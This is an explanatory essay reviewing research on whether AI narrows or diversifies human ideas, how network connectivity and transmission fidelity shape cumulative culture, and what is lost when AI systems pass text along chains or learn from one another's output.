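In science, the concern is whether AI leads people to work on more similar questions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI. Most of these predate chatbots and used older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who didn't.

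Hao and colleagues placed the papers on a map of topics, took random batches of equal size and measured how widely each batch spread across the map. The AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. The best explanation Hao and colleagues found is that AI needs data, so it draws scientists to questions that already have a lot of it.

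This evidence that AI is narrowing science is weaker than it sounds. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, could well cover less ground than papers in general, and adding them doesn't make science as a whole narrower. AI would narrow science only if scientists had given up other topics to use it, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They also found that the papers following up a single AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those following up a single ordinary paper, so AI papers don't seem to lead to narrower work.

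### When people build on each other's ideas

In most of these experiments, each person works alone and the researchers pool the results. A few researchers have instead let people see and change what others made.

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) asked 844 people to think of creative uses for everyday things such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each person ranked six example ideas. In the control condition, the examples came from people, mostly earlier participants in the same chain of 20. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT.

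Ashkinaze and colleagues found that in chains without AI, people's ideas became more alike with each turn because everyone was borrowing from the same recent examples. When many AI ideas were mixed in, this did not happen, and ideas across the whole condition were more diverse. The difference was 0.26 when the AI ideas were unlabeled and 0.31 when they were labeled, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. With only a few AI ideas, diversity increased little or not at all. Adding AI ideas did not raise the creativity scores that an automatic scorer gave people's ideas.

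Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, ran a longer experiment with 879 people and the model GPT-4o. They arranged participants in five-by-five grids, one with only people, one with only AI, and one with a mixture. Every grid started from the same story, about a man named John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, the participant at each position chose a story from a neighbouring position and rewrote it.

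The AI-only stories were the most diverse at first, but they became more alike as the rounds went on. The stories in the mixed grid started out about as diverse as those in the human-only grid and ended up the most diverse of all. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while the AI dropped them and kept drifting towards words like "cosmic", "celestial" and "dreams". In the mixed grid, people kept parts of the story and the AI added new material.

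Averaged over all 25 rounds, the AI-only grid was still the most diverse. Raters also found its stories much more creative, giving them an average of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the human-only grid and 2.3 for the mixed grid. The 625 people in the human-only condition wrote one story each, just enough to fill one grid for 25 rounds, so each condition seems to have run only once, and a second run could have ended differently.

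In October 2026, some of the same researchers found almost the opposite for AI working alone (Li, Hu and colleagues, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*). Each story passed through a chain of six participants, who in turn planned, wrote, reviewed, revised, reviewed again and revised again. On a scale where 0 means identical, stories from all-human chains had a diversity of 0.53, and those from all-AI chains only 0.19. Raters again preferred the AI's stories, by 5.1 to 4.35 out of 7.

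Two AI chains that started from the same prompt both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as a replacement for a dead daughter. Of two human chains given this prompt, one produced a happy story about an AI waking up and the other a story about scientists who fear that an AI will wake up. People more often dropped or transformed parts of the story they received. Much of the AI's revision was rewording, which moves a text slightly on the map of meanings, so the diversity of the AI stories rose a little with each revision although the plots barely changed.

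Li and colleagues then had a person do one kind of stage in each chain and left the rest to the AI. The final stories had a diversity of 0.40 when people did the revising, 0.36 when a person did the planning, 0.28 when a person wrote the first draft and 0.21 when people only reviewed. When a person wrote the draft, later AI revisions removed much of the variety. More of it survived when a person wrote the plan, and those stories still got ratings close to those of all-AI chains. Human revisers added the most variety, but their stories scored the lowest of the four on creativity. All four arrangements produced much less diverse stories than people working without AI.

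Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo in this experiment, which was an old model by then. They set its randomness to half the default because earlier work had found that this reduces diversity only slightly. Still, a newer model might do better, as Wright and colleagues' results for facts suggest.

### Why the studies disagree

Shiiku and colleagues started every story from the same place, so stories scored as more diverse when they moved away from it. Li and colleagues started each story separately from a short prompt, so stories scored as more diverse when they went in different directions. The AI seems to move far from its starting point but end up in much the same place each time, while people move a shorter distance and scatter. That would make AI look diverse in the first experiment and uniform in the second. The measures also differed in that Shiiku and colleagues compared the stories'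 words, while Li and colleagues compared their meanings.

In Shiiku and colleagues' experiment, staying faithful to earlier stories lowers diversity, because people who keep the same elements, such as John and the cat, write similar stories. But a group that discards everything each round can stay very diverse without ever building on earlier work.

The effect also depends on how many people use AI. Suppose half of a large population uses the chatbot and sets its stories near the lighthouse, while the other half writes unaided. Pick two stories at random. A quarter of the time, both are unaided, and they are 2 km apart on average. A quarter of the time, both are lighthouse stories, and they are 1 km apart. The rest of the time there is one of each, and they are 4 km apart on average. The average gap is therefore 2.75 km, compared with 2 km if nobody used the chatbot. In this example, diversity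 peaks when 40% of writers use the chatbot and drops below its original level only when more than 80% do.

This would explain how AI can raise diversity in mixed groups and lower it when everyone uses AI. Youngblood and colleagues similarly conclude that the outcome depends on which people and machines are present, in what proportions and how they are connected. But diversity rises in the example only if the chatbot's suggestions are very different from what people would have thought of themselves. If the chatbot had sent everyone to the town hall, diversity would have fallen from the first user onwards.

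The effect also seems to depend on how much of the work AI does. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, people saw a few AI ideas among other examples, then had to come up with their own. Doshi and Hauser's writers could start from an idea the AI had written. In Li and colleagues' all-AI chains, the AI wrote everything. Across these studies, the more the AI wrote, the more alike the results were. This fits the difference between using AI as a complement and using it as a substitute, although nobody has varied the amount of help within one large experiment.

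The one-round experiments may also exaggerate the harm, because they compare AI users with people working in isolation, whose ideas are about as diverse as they can be. Outside the laboratory, writers read other writers and toymakers look at other toys. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' control chains, people could see each other's ideas, and those ideas quickly became alike without AI.

### Does culture push back?

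Some expect people to resist sameness. Once a phrase or style becomes common, it no longer makes anyone stand out, so people who want attention have a reason to try something else. They have another reason if the style suggests that a chatbot did the work.

There is a little evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike. *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* covers 4,820 reports that psychology students wrote between 2016 and 2025. Words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", became much more common until 2024, then declined in 2025, possibly because students were hiding their use of AI. If so, they may have changed the words and kept the AI's ideas. The decline shows that people can drop a style within a year or so once it becomes embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of whether their arguments became more varied.

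Ashkinaze and colleagues found some resistance to AI's ideas as well as its style. For people who considered themselves uncreative, seeing many AI ideas had less influence when the ideas were labelled as AI-made. The label did not have this effect on people who considered themselves creative. When people knew which ideas came from AI, they may have relied on them more for the harder objects, but this is a guess because there were only five objects.

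Another reply is that culture was becoming more uniform before chatbots. Youngblood and colleagues report that, across four centuries of recorded games of Go, openings were most diverse in the early 1980s. The decline since then coincided with a change from many small groups of players to a few large ones, which began well before AlphaGo. AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption by comparison. This is a good reason not to blame AI for every loss of diversity, but Go may not be a good guide to writing, because players who use AI to check their moves still have to play the game themselves.

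People's own tastes can also make their ideas more alike. Youngblood and colleagues studied 130,882 lines of descent on Artbreeder, a website where users make images by altering other users' AI-generated images. Users preferred to build on simpler and less novel images, even though the more novel ones led to more popular results. Over time, users' choices moved the images towards a few themes that the image generator had made easy to produce.

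### Making AI more varied

Turning up a model's randomness doesn't work well as a way to get more varied ideas. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's, and making the chatbots choose words more randomly led them to produce nonsense. Since the answers were similar across all 22 systems, switching to another company's chatbot may not help much either.

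Asking AI directly for variety works better. Wan and Kalman (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*. They told the AI to take on ten different characters and used these to generate 300 story plots. People who started from these plots wrote stories as diverse as those of people without AI, and possibly more diverse when each writer saw only one plot. Wan and Kalman conclude that AI may make stories alike because people deploy it in a uniform way, and that designers can avoid this.

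However, variety benefits the group more than the writer who asks for it, so whoever runs the chatbot would have to build it in.

Models also make more diverse claims when they read sources before answering. In Wright and colleagues' study, claims were about 1.7 times as diverse when models worked from web pages as when they relied on what they had learned in training. The gain was larger for topics with more varied pages, such as those about the United States. This benefit will shrink if AI writes more and more of the web. That would be a smaller version of the problem of models learning from their own output.

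Youngblood and colleagues mention other approaches, including combining different models in one network, which helped somewhat, and pairing a model with a search program that keeps generating and selecting variants. They also report that asking people to borrow from a distant field reliably makes their ideas more original, but the same request doesn't change a model's output.

### Does sameness slow down invention?

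The effects in these studies range from small to very large, depending mostly on how much of the work the AI does. For people who use AI as a helper, the best single estimate is a third of a standard deviation. Whether that slows the ratchet is a separate question, because these studies measured how similar texts were in wording or meaning, while Henrich's dispersion (β) is the spread in how good people's results are.

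Sourati and colleagues' figures are the easiest to compare with the assumptions of Zhong and colleagues, who assumed that AI cuts dispersion by 5% when it helps and by 50% when it does the work. A fall of 21–50% in variance is a fall of 11–29% in standard deviation, the kind of spread that β describes, which lies between the two assumptions. But Sourati and colleagues' figures are for the complexity of people's writing, which is weak evidence about inventions. Two chemists can polish their abstracts with the same chatbot and report completely different reactions. Violin makers copied the outlines of one another's instruments for centuries while the sound holes went on improving. Wording can also become more varied while the ideas stay the same, as when Li and colleagues' AI reworded the same plot again and again and scored higher for diversity.

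Similar ideas are a more serious problem than similar sentences, because if nine people invent the same toy, the group has tried one toy instead of nine. But more attempts can make up for some of the loss. Youngblood and colleagues cite a study of books on Amazon, where the number of new releases roughly tripled as AI-assisted books spread. Average quality fell, but enough additional good books came out to raise the estimated value to readers by about 7%.

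Doshi and Hauser come closest to measuring the spread in quality that matters for cumulative culture, because people rated how good each story was. AI raised the weakest writers' stories to about the level of the strongest writers' and did not change how good the strongest writers' stories were. This fits the assumption by Zhong and colleagues that AI lowers learning error and narrows the spread. The next generation would have had many more good stories to copy, but hardly any that were better than the best ones people wrote without AI.

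## How much connection between people is best?

In Henrich's formula, N is the number of people who learn from one another. The formula therefore implies that joining two groups always helps, because everyone can then copy the most skilled person in either. A chatbot that everyone consults would join all groups into one. But the formula measures skill on a single scale, so it leaves out inventions that combine different things, as the wheelbarrow combines a lever with a wheel. If everyone copies the best lever maker, nobody is left to work on wheels.

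### A remedy that needs two discoveries

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested this with 144 students in Montpellier, who played a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 tries at making a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients. The best combinations unlocked new ingredients along two lines, A and B, and each new ingredient made better remedies possible. After the third step on either line, further progress required combining the third ingredients from both, A3 and B3.

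In 12 groups, every player saw after each try what the other five had made. In the other 12, players worked in three pairs and for the first 36 tries saw only their partner's remedies. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three tries and then went back.

| | Found A3 | Found B3 | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected groups | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Pairs with visits | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

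If connection made no difference, a gap as wide as seven groups to none would occur by chance about once in 220 such experiments. All seven groups later combined the two ingredients.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. In almost 70% of cases, players took up a useful new ingredient within two tries of its discovery, so the whole group was soon working on the same line. Starting again on the other line would have meant worse remedies for a while. On average, these groups stopped improving after 35 tries.

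Separation didn't guarantee variety. In three of the five groups of pairs that failed, all the pairs happened to choose the same line. In the other two, the pairs were on different lines until the less successful pairs saw something better during the visits, and then everyone ended up on one line.

Derex and Boyd designed their game so that players had to combine the two lines to advance. The result shows that connection can prevent such a combination, but not how often real inventions depend on one. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, better-connected groups did better on a hard problem. Players searched a map for the most valuable spot and could jump anywhere on any turn, so one lucky guess could rescue a group that had settled for a poor spot. Derex and Boyd reply that technology doesn't allow such jumps, because later inventions depend on earlier ones. This seems right for most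 technology, but less so for problems like choosing a slogan or a price.

### Variety against forgetting

Players in the remedy game could look up how to make any ingredient they had found, so the game left out a main benefit of being connected, that others can remember what you forget. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) includes forgetting in a simulation of 600 people. Each invention makes two more possible. People copy members of their own group, make more mistakes with complex inventions, and occasionally visit another group.

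The researchers varied how much a person must know before improving on an invention. When people needed to know only the steps leading up to it, a single group of 600 reached the highest complexity, and splitting it only did harm. When improving on an invention five steps up required knowing about eight items, some from other branches, five groups of 120 did best. When it required about 13, ten groups of 60 did best. Sixty groups of ten always did badly because they couldn't hold on to complex inventions long enough to build on them. More frequent visits made the groups more alike, which also reduced the benefit of splitting.

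The effect of connection may not be gradual. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (Smolla and Akçay, 2019) describes a different simulation, in which better-connected groups became more skilled at fewer things, and skill jumped suddenly once people had about five neighbours each.

The best amount of connection depends on what people are trying to learn or invent. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (2020), Derex and Mesoudi suggest that dense networks may be critical for skills that are hard to learn, because learners need several demonstrations. Ideas that are easy to copy and judge may develop faster in sparse networks. They also distinguish structural barriers, where people never meet, from behavioural ones, where people meet but don't share. In one foraging population, people shared what they knew about medicinal plants mostly with spouses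 and relatives, but shared knowledge of other plants more widely. The same people can therefore form one network for some kinds of knowledge and many small networks for others.

Chatbots weaken both kinds of barrier, at least for written knowledge. A person can learn a technique from them without meeting anyone who practises it or persuading anyone to teach it.

Derex and Mesoudi describe models in which contact between long-separated groups speeds up change much more than the larger number of learners alone would explain, because the groups have become different and have more to offer each other. In some models the gain is temporary. If AI works like this, it could produce a burst of new combinations in its first years and a slowdown later, once the communities it connected have become alike. Measurements from the early years would then overstate AI's long-term benefit.

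### An algorithm with a complete list

In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2025) simulated what happens when people can learn from an algorithm as well as from their neighbours. Their model has 100 people in a random network. Culture consists of traits, which stand for skills, tools or ideas. Each trait belongs to one of 100 branches and has a level, with no upper limit. A person can hold only one trait per level and must build up level by level. For example, they need a level 4 trait, from any branch, before they can acquire a level 5 trait.

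A trait's level represents its complexity, and a separate, random payoff represents its usefulness. Roughly half of all possible traits are worth nothing, and a few are worth about 50. A trait can therefore be complex but nearly useless, like a tool with many features that nobody needs.

People start with no traits and an effort budget of 1,000. In each round, every person goes through these steps:

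1. With a probability of 1 in 100, the person dies, and a newcomer without any traits takes their place.
2. With probability r, the person consults the algorithm, which has a complete list of the traits discovered so far and their payoffs. It recommends the most valuable trait at the person's next level, and the person acquires it for 1 unit of effort.
3. Otherwise, the person looks at the neighbour with the highest total payoff. If that neighbour has reached a higher level, the person copies the neighbour's trait at the next level for 5 units.
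4. A person who found nothing to copy tries to invent something, by picking a branch at random and paying 10 units whether or not the trait there is worth anything.

Without the algorithm, people with more neighbours reached higher levels but discovered fewer different traits between them. Average payoff was highest when people had a moderate number of neighbours.

As people relied more on the algorithm, complexity rose steadily, while average payoff rose and then fell. The highest payoff came in a very sparse network, where people had one neighbour on average and consulted the algorithm about 70% of the time. In denser networks, the best achievable payoff was lower. Relying only on neighbours or only on the algorithm was never best at any network density. This held for other network shapes and other costs, though the costs changed exactly where the peak fell.

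### Why the mixture wins

People in this model invent only when they find nothing to copy. If everyone always consults the algorithm, people invent only at the highest level anyone has reached. Once somebody finds a level-5 trait with any value, for example, everyone who reaches that level copies it and nobody looks for a better one. The population therefore advances quickly but keeps roughly the first useful trait found at each level.

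A rough calculation shows how much payoff people can lose by settling for the first worthwhile trait they find. The model sets each payoff by drawing a number from an exponential distribution, squaring it and doubling the result. If the distribution has a mean of 1, the first worthwhile trait found at a level is worth 6.5 on average, while the best of ten worthwhile traits is worth about 27.

Neighbours improve the result largely because people often can't learn anything from them. In a random network where people have one neighbour on average, about 37% have none, and many others have a neighbour who knows no more than they do. These people have to invent at levels where others have already found something. The algorithm adds their discoveries to its list, and later learners get the best of them for 1 unit.

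One of the researchers' comparisons supports this explanation. Without the algorithm, people who copied a random neighbour did considerably worse than those who copied the most successful one, but with heavy use of the algorithm they did better. Random neighbours seldom had anything to teach, so people invented more, and the algorithm spread their inventions.

In this model, therefore, invention seems to complement the algorithm, although the paper's title suggests that learning from other people does. The model can't fully separate the two, because nobody in it can choose to invent while there is something to copy. A version in which people sometimes skipped copying would settle the question.

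The costs of 10, 5 and 1 matter less than one might expect. A person lives for 100 rounds on average, so someone who only invented would spend 1,000 units over an average life. Czaplicka and colleagues also found that the costs affected the level people reached much more than the payoff they received. The main advantage of copying here is that it always produces something, while about half of all attempts at invention fail.

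Limiting connection helps in both Czaplicka and colleagues' model and Derex and Boyd's remedy game, but for different reasons. The model leaves out recombination, so alternatives matter only because one of them may be better. In the game, A and B were equally good, and the gain came from combining them. The general conclusion has some support, since two such different mechanisms lead to it.

However, the result depends on people stopping their search as soon as they have something to copy. Derex and Boyd's players mostly did this, and so do many people with a deadline, but a researcher might get a standard answer from a chatbot and then try to beat it. The 70% figure also depends on a very simple network and a perfect recommender, so it isn't advice about how often to use AI.

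### Is a chatbot like this recommender?

Like the recommender, a popular chatbot is cheap, adjusts to what the user already knows and, above all, is the same source for everybody. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that AI can expose people to the same ideas without connecting them to each other. Two laboratories that have never been in contact may be trying the same thing because both asked the same system. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compares many people relying on one family of models to "full connectivity to one very persuasive neighbor".

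*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on networks of people, AI systems and both. In groups of people, dense networks do best on easy problems because good solutions spread quickly, while sparser ones do better on hard problems because they preserve more alternatives. Groups of AI systems do best in moderately sparse networks, which let useful information through but limit the spread of mistakes. Hemmatian and colleagues expect an AI at the centre of a network to make people agree too early on hard problems, unless its designers deliberately make it more varied. They present this as a conjecture because researchers have hardly tested it in mixed groups.

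Real chatbots also differ from the recommender. A chatbot has no complete list of discoveries and usually can't tell which of them work best, so it may recommend what people have written about most. Users would then lose variety, as in the model, without getting the best trait in return. But a chatbot doesn't give everyone the same answer, and a user can ask for ten options instead of one, so users may lose less variety than in the model.

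Czaplicka and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out AI's ability to invent, which is the model's largest difference from real AI. In the model, progress suffers because people stop searching at levels where something already works. An AI that kept searching at those levels could supply the missing alternatives, and heavy reliance on it might then not lower payoffs.

### Several systems, specialists and separate communities

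Suppose the model had ten algorithms, each serving a tenth of the people and listing only its own users' discoveries. Even if everyone always relied on an algorithm, there would be about ten traits at each level instead of one. By the calculation above, the best would be worth about 27, but users would still average 6.5 until somebody compared the lists. Competition between AI systems helps in this way only if the systems differ and people can move between them.

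Today's AI systems probably differ less than their number suggests. Developers train them on much of the same text, and the 22 chatbots that Wenger and Kenett tested gave similar answers. Small models trained on selected material may be more distinctive. Youngblood and colleagues mention artists who train their own small models and use the models' quirks as a personal style.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare one general AI with several specialists. The model has two communities, each with first-hand evidence about a different topic, such as local health care or local industry. People repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people around them and with the output of an AI, which learns from people's beliefs. In the model, specialist AIs, each trained on the community that knows its topic, always bring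 beliefs closer to the truth than they would be without AI. Replacing them with one general AI makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

The reason is that the general AI has to give each community the same weight on both topics, but accuracy about health requires a lot of weight on the first community and accuracy about industry requires a lot on the second. Keeping the weights the same across topics is a strong assumption, because a large language model can learn to rely on nurses for one question and engineers for another. Acemoglu and colleagues model beliefs about facts, not inventions, and leave competition between several general systems to future work.

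Separate communities preserve variety only if they don't all consult the same AI. If they do, the boundaries between them would no longer keep their ideas apart. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, such boundaries also protected the use of AI as a complement. Taking the AI away for a while might not restore independence. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* warns that people can go on thinking within a shared frame after the material that produced it is gone.

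Another possibility is to keep people connected but choose more carefully what they share. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and improve rules for sharing knowledge among ten simulated players. The players combined elements to discover new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. The best rules led to 37% more discoveries than the best standard network.

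The rules worked because they considered what each player already knew. Some sent a recipe to players who had one of its ingredients but not the result, or warned players about combinations that had already failed. That reduces the duplicated work that held back larger groups in the totem game. Several rules divided the players into specialised groups, and some of those rules had players share mostly within their own group at first and between groups later.

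When Colas and colleagues kept the same pattern of who shared with whom and when, but chose the shared recipes at random, discoveries fell from 88 to 67, about what players achieved with no sharing at all. In this game, then, the pattern of sharing mattered much less than which recipes were shared. But the rules need access to everything each player knows, and the researchers haven't yet tested them on people. Real inventors may have good reasons not to show a central system their unfinished work.

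## How faithfully and how cheaply AI passes knowledge on

In Czaplicka and colleagues' model, the algorithm never forgets or garbles a trait, but human teachers and real AI systems do both. Teaching also takes time, and people who spend years learning what others have found have less time to discover anything new. AI could change both how accurately knowledge is passed on and how long that takes, and several models suggest that even modest changes in either would matter a great deal.

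### How many teachers a skill needs

In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) modeled when a skill can survive. Each learner in the model either picks up the skill or doesn't. Let x be the share of people who have the skill, and let p be the chance that one lesson from a skilled person succeeds. This p measures transmission fidelity, or how reliably a skill passes from one person to the next.

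Suppose each learner takes one lesson from a randomly chosen person, and only people who have the skill can teach it. If a share x of people have the skill and their lessons succeed with probability p, the skilled share of the next generation is px. Since p is below 1, the share shrinks each generation. If p is 0.4 and everyone starts out skilled, 40% of the next generation have the skill, then 16%, then 6%.

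Now suppose each learner takes k lessons, each from a different random person. A learner misses out only if every lesson fails, so the share settles where

x = 1 − (1 − px)^k

With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the share of people with the skill settles at about 44%. Each lesson then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.18, so all three lessons fail for 56% of learners. The other 44% acquire the skill, which keeps the share steady.

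Enquist and colleagues prove that the skill lasts only if pk is greater than 1. Each skilled person gives k lessons on average, and each lesson succeeds with probability p. While the skill is rare, they therefore pass it on to pk learners, so it spreads like an infection if pk is above 1 and dies out if it isn't. Near this threshold, small differences in p have large effects. If each learner has three teachers, the skill disappears at p = 0.3, settles at 14% of people at p = 0.35, and reaches 76% at p = 0.5.

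Extra lessons from the same teacher can't replace extra teachers. If each lesson from a skilled teacher succeeds with probability p = 0.4, three lessons pass the skill on 78% of the time, but a learner whose only teacher lacks the skill never learns it. The share of people with the skill therefore falls by 22% each generation, to only 9% after ten generations.

Some people might rediscover a lost skill, but this would preserve only skills that are easy to rediscover. To keep 90% of people skilled with one teacher each and a copying fidelity of p = 0.9, about 47% would have to be able to find the skill unaided. Fidelity that high is also rare. Even birdsong, which birds copy unusually well and from several tutors, has an error rate of 15–25% per generation.

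### Why a small gain in fidelity can matter so much

Cumulative culture requires people to build on skills as well as keep them. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates a group that starts with two simple traits. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents a new simple trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one. The rate of loss stands in for fidelity, since traits that people copy well last longer.

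Loss mattered far more than any kind of creativity. It explained 75% of the variation in how rich the cultures became, while the rate of combination explained 30% and the rate of new invention almost nothing. Cumulative culture appeared only when loss made up at most half of all events, and it grew much richer when that share fell from 50% to 40%.

The threshold at one half is almost built into the model, because below it the group gains traits more often than it loses them. But Lewis and Laland also varied the four rates independently, and loss still mattered most. They found that good memory has a drawback too, because groups that often modified traits and seldom lost any collected many mediocre versions and never settled on the best.

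A more recent model concerns beliefs. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, put learners in a situation much like drawing marbles from a bag that is 70% red, 20% green and 10% blue. Each learner draws one marble, updates an estimate of the mixture, and passes the estimate to the next generation through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. (One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

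After 20 generations, learners with a channel of less than about 7 bits did worse than the first generation, which had learned from nobody. With somewhat more capacity, estimates worsened for a few generations, recovered, then levelled off. Above about 10 bits, they kept improving almost as fast as with perfect communication. In between, a difference of a fraction of a bit could determine whether knowledge kept growing. The exact numbers depend on the task.

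Poor communication can be worse than none because it passes on unfounded confidence. Even the best possible channel that carries zero bits mostly gives each newcomer the belief of somebody who has already seen nine marbles, three of each colour. A newcomer who then draws a red marble estimates that 38% of the marbles are red. Someone who started with no opinion and drew the same marble would estimate 50%, closer to the true 70%.

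Prystawski and colleagues also prove that better communication stops helping at some point. Once beliefs are passed on perfectly, progress depends on how much each new observation adds.

### One teacher for everybody

An AI teacher could raise p by explaining something in several ways until the learner understands. It also makes lessons cheap enough that people can take many more of them. The biggest change is that the teacher no longer has to be a random person who may lack the skill.

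Enquist and colleagues worked out what happens when learners can always find a skilled teacher. The share of people with the skill reaches 1 − (1 − p)^k within one generation, where p is the chance that a lesson succeeds and k is the number of lessons. There is no threshold below which the skill dies out. With p = 0.4, one lesson keeps the skill alive in 40% of people, three lessons in 78% and ten in 99%. The researchers called this an upper limit because finding a skilled person takes time. A chatbot nearly removes that search time for anything people have written down clearly, and it could even bring back a skill that nobody alive has. For skills that people have never put into words, such as how hard to press a knife into thin wood, p may stay close to zero.

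Some evidence suggests that a machine can pass on what it has found out itself. In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played unfamiliar video games. Some had only their own experience, while others also read advice from an earlier player, either a person or a computer model that had worked out the rules by playing. The advice helped both people and models learn faster by steering them away from risky moves, and knowledge passed successfully between the two.

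Learners who share a single teacher pick up the same mistakes. If each human teacher independently gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, a learner who asks three teachers and goes with the majority is wrong about 3% of the time. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes half as many mistakes as each of these teachers, but learners who rely on it do worse than those who ask three teachers, because asking the AI again usually brings the same answer. If human teachers are wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time, and the AI is the better choice.

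Mistakes are also harder to notice when everyone shares them, because people who learned something wrong don't meet others who learned it right. But a developer who finds the error can correct it for everyone at once, which human teachers can't do.

A shared AI teacher can also hide the loss of human teachers. Suppose people who had three human teachers now take two of their three lessons from an AI that always has the skill, and p is still 0.4. The share of people with the skill rises from 44% to 75%. But each person now takes only one lesson from another person, which isn't enough to sustain the skill without the AI. If the AI disappeared and people still took only that one lesson, the share would fall to 30% in the next generation, then 12%, then 5%.

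### What survives a chain of AI systems

AI systems increasingly pass text to one another. One program may summarise a report, a second translate it and a third rewrite it for a newsletter. Researchers study this with transmission chains, in which each participant's output becomes the next one's input, as in the game of telephone.

In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT stories from earlier studies of people and found that it favoured much the same content as people do, including negative and threatening details and gender stereotypes. In 2025, Jérémy Perez and colleagues found that looser instructions made texts drift more strongly towards a common form.

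Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used longer chains and had people read the final texts. They ran 100 separate chains for each text, each with 100 steps of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, they instructed the model to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent".

One text was an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 items in it, such as names, sums, quotations and expressions of doubt. On average 8.8 of them, or 34%, survived, and the text shrank from 195 words to about 50. The city's name always survived, and the council's name did half the time. Half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one step. At that rate, about one hedge in eight would remain in the three-step newsletter.

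Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. A steady loss of 5% per step would have left less than 1% of the items after 100 steps, so the model must have been copying what remained almost perfectly. But a stable text doesn't prove faithful copying, because it may have reached the form that the model tends to produce. Claidière and Sperber (2009) made a related argument in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, that imitation among animals isn't accurate enough to keep traditions stable by itself.

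Other texts drifted in predictable directions. Ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, but all ended up moderately confident, and 98.5% of the variation between them disappeared. A discussion of data privacy that gave three points of view kept fewer than one of them on average, and often turned into a framework of principles or a numbered list. When a text contained four arguments about a political question, the more persuasive ones were preserved better, whichever side they supported.

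The model also turned some feelings into more cheerful ones. Only 4% of posts that expressed disgust still did so after 100 steps, and most of the others now expressed hope. Anxiety survived in 96% of chains, but in only 27% when the researchers asked the model to present the text to a human reader. This is nearly the opposite of the bias toward negative content that Acerbi and Stubbersfield found in 2023, though the models, texts and measures differed.

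In each reader study, about 200 people read either an original text or the version that came out of the chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the transmitted version. Only 1% of those who read the transmitted version could identify the councilman who had voted against the plan. Readers rated the transmitted sweetener passages 0.6 to 0.9 points more credible than the originals on a seven-point scale.

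Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that such text seems more authoritative while telling people less. Their evidence is fairly indirect, because the loss of facts and the gain in credibility come from different texts. The original sweetener passages were also strange, with phrases like "mathematical fact" at one extreme, so readers may have been right to trust a moderate version more. Readers of the shortened library article also noticed that it was less informative.

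The instruction to share the important parts also encourages the model to shorten the text, and 100 rounds of shortening is an extreme case. There was no chain of people for comparison, and people also lose a lot of information when they pass messages along. The loss of hedges is still a concern for ordinary use because it happens within a few steps. The same kind of loss also hurt the learners with the narrow channel, who received beliefs without a fair indication of how much evidence supported them.

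In all these chains, each step after the first has only the previous summary to work from. A system that also gave each step the original article would lose much less, for the same reason that three teachers are better than one.

### When models learn from models

The same problem can arise between generations of AI. If new models learn from text that older models wrote, errors could build up, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

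When AI models learn from text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of a thousand, and each model writes a thousand documents for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If the successor learns from nothing else, the fact is then lost permanently. Each model in such a chain has only one parent, and Enquist and colleagues have modelled what happens to traditions passed on this way.

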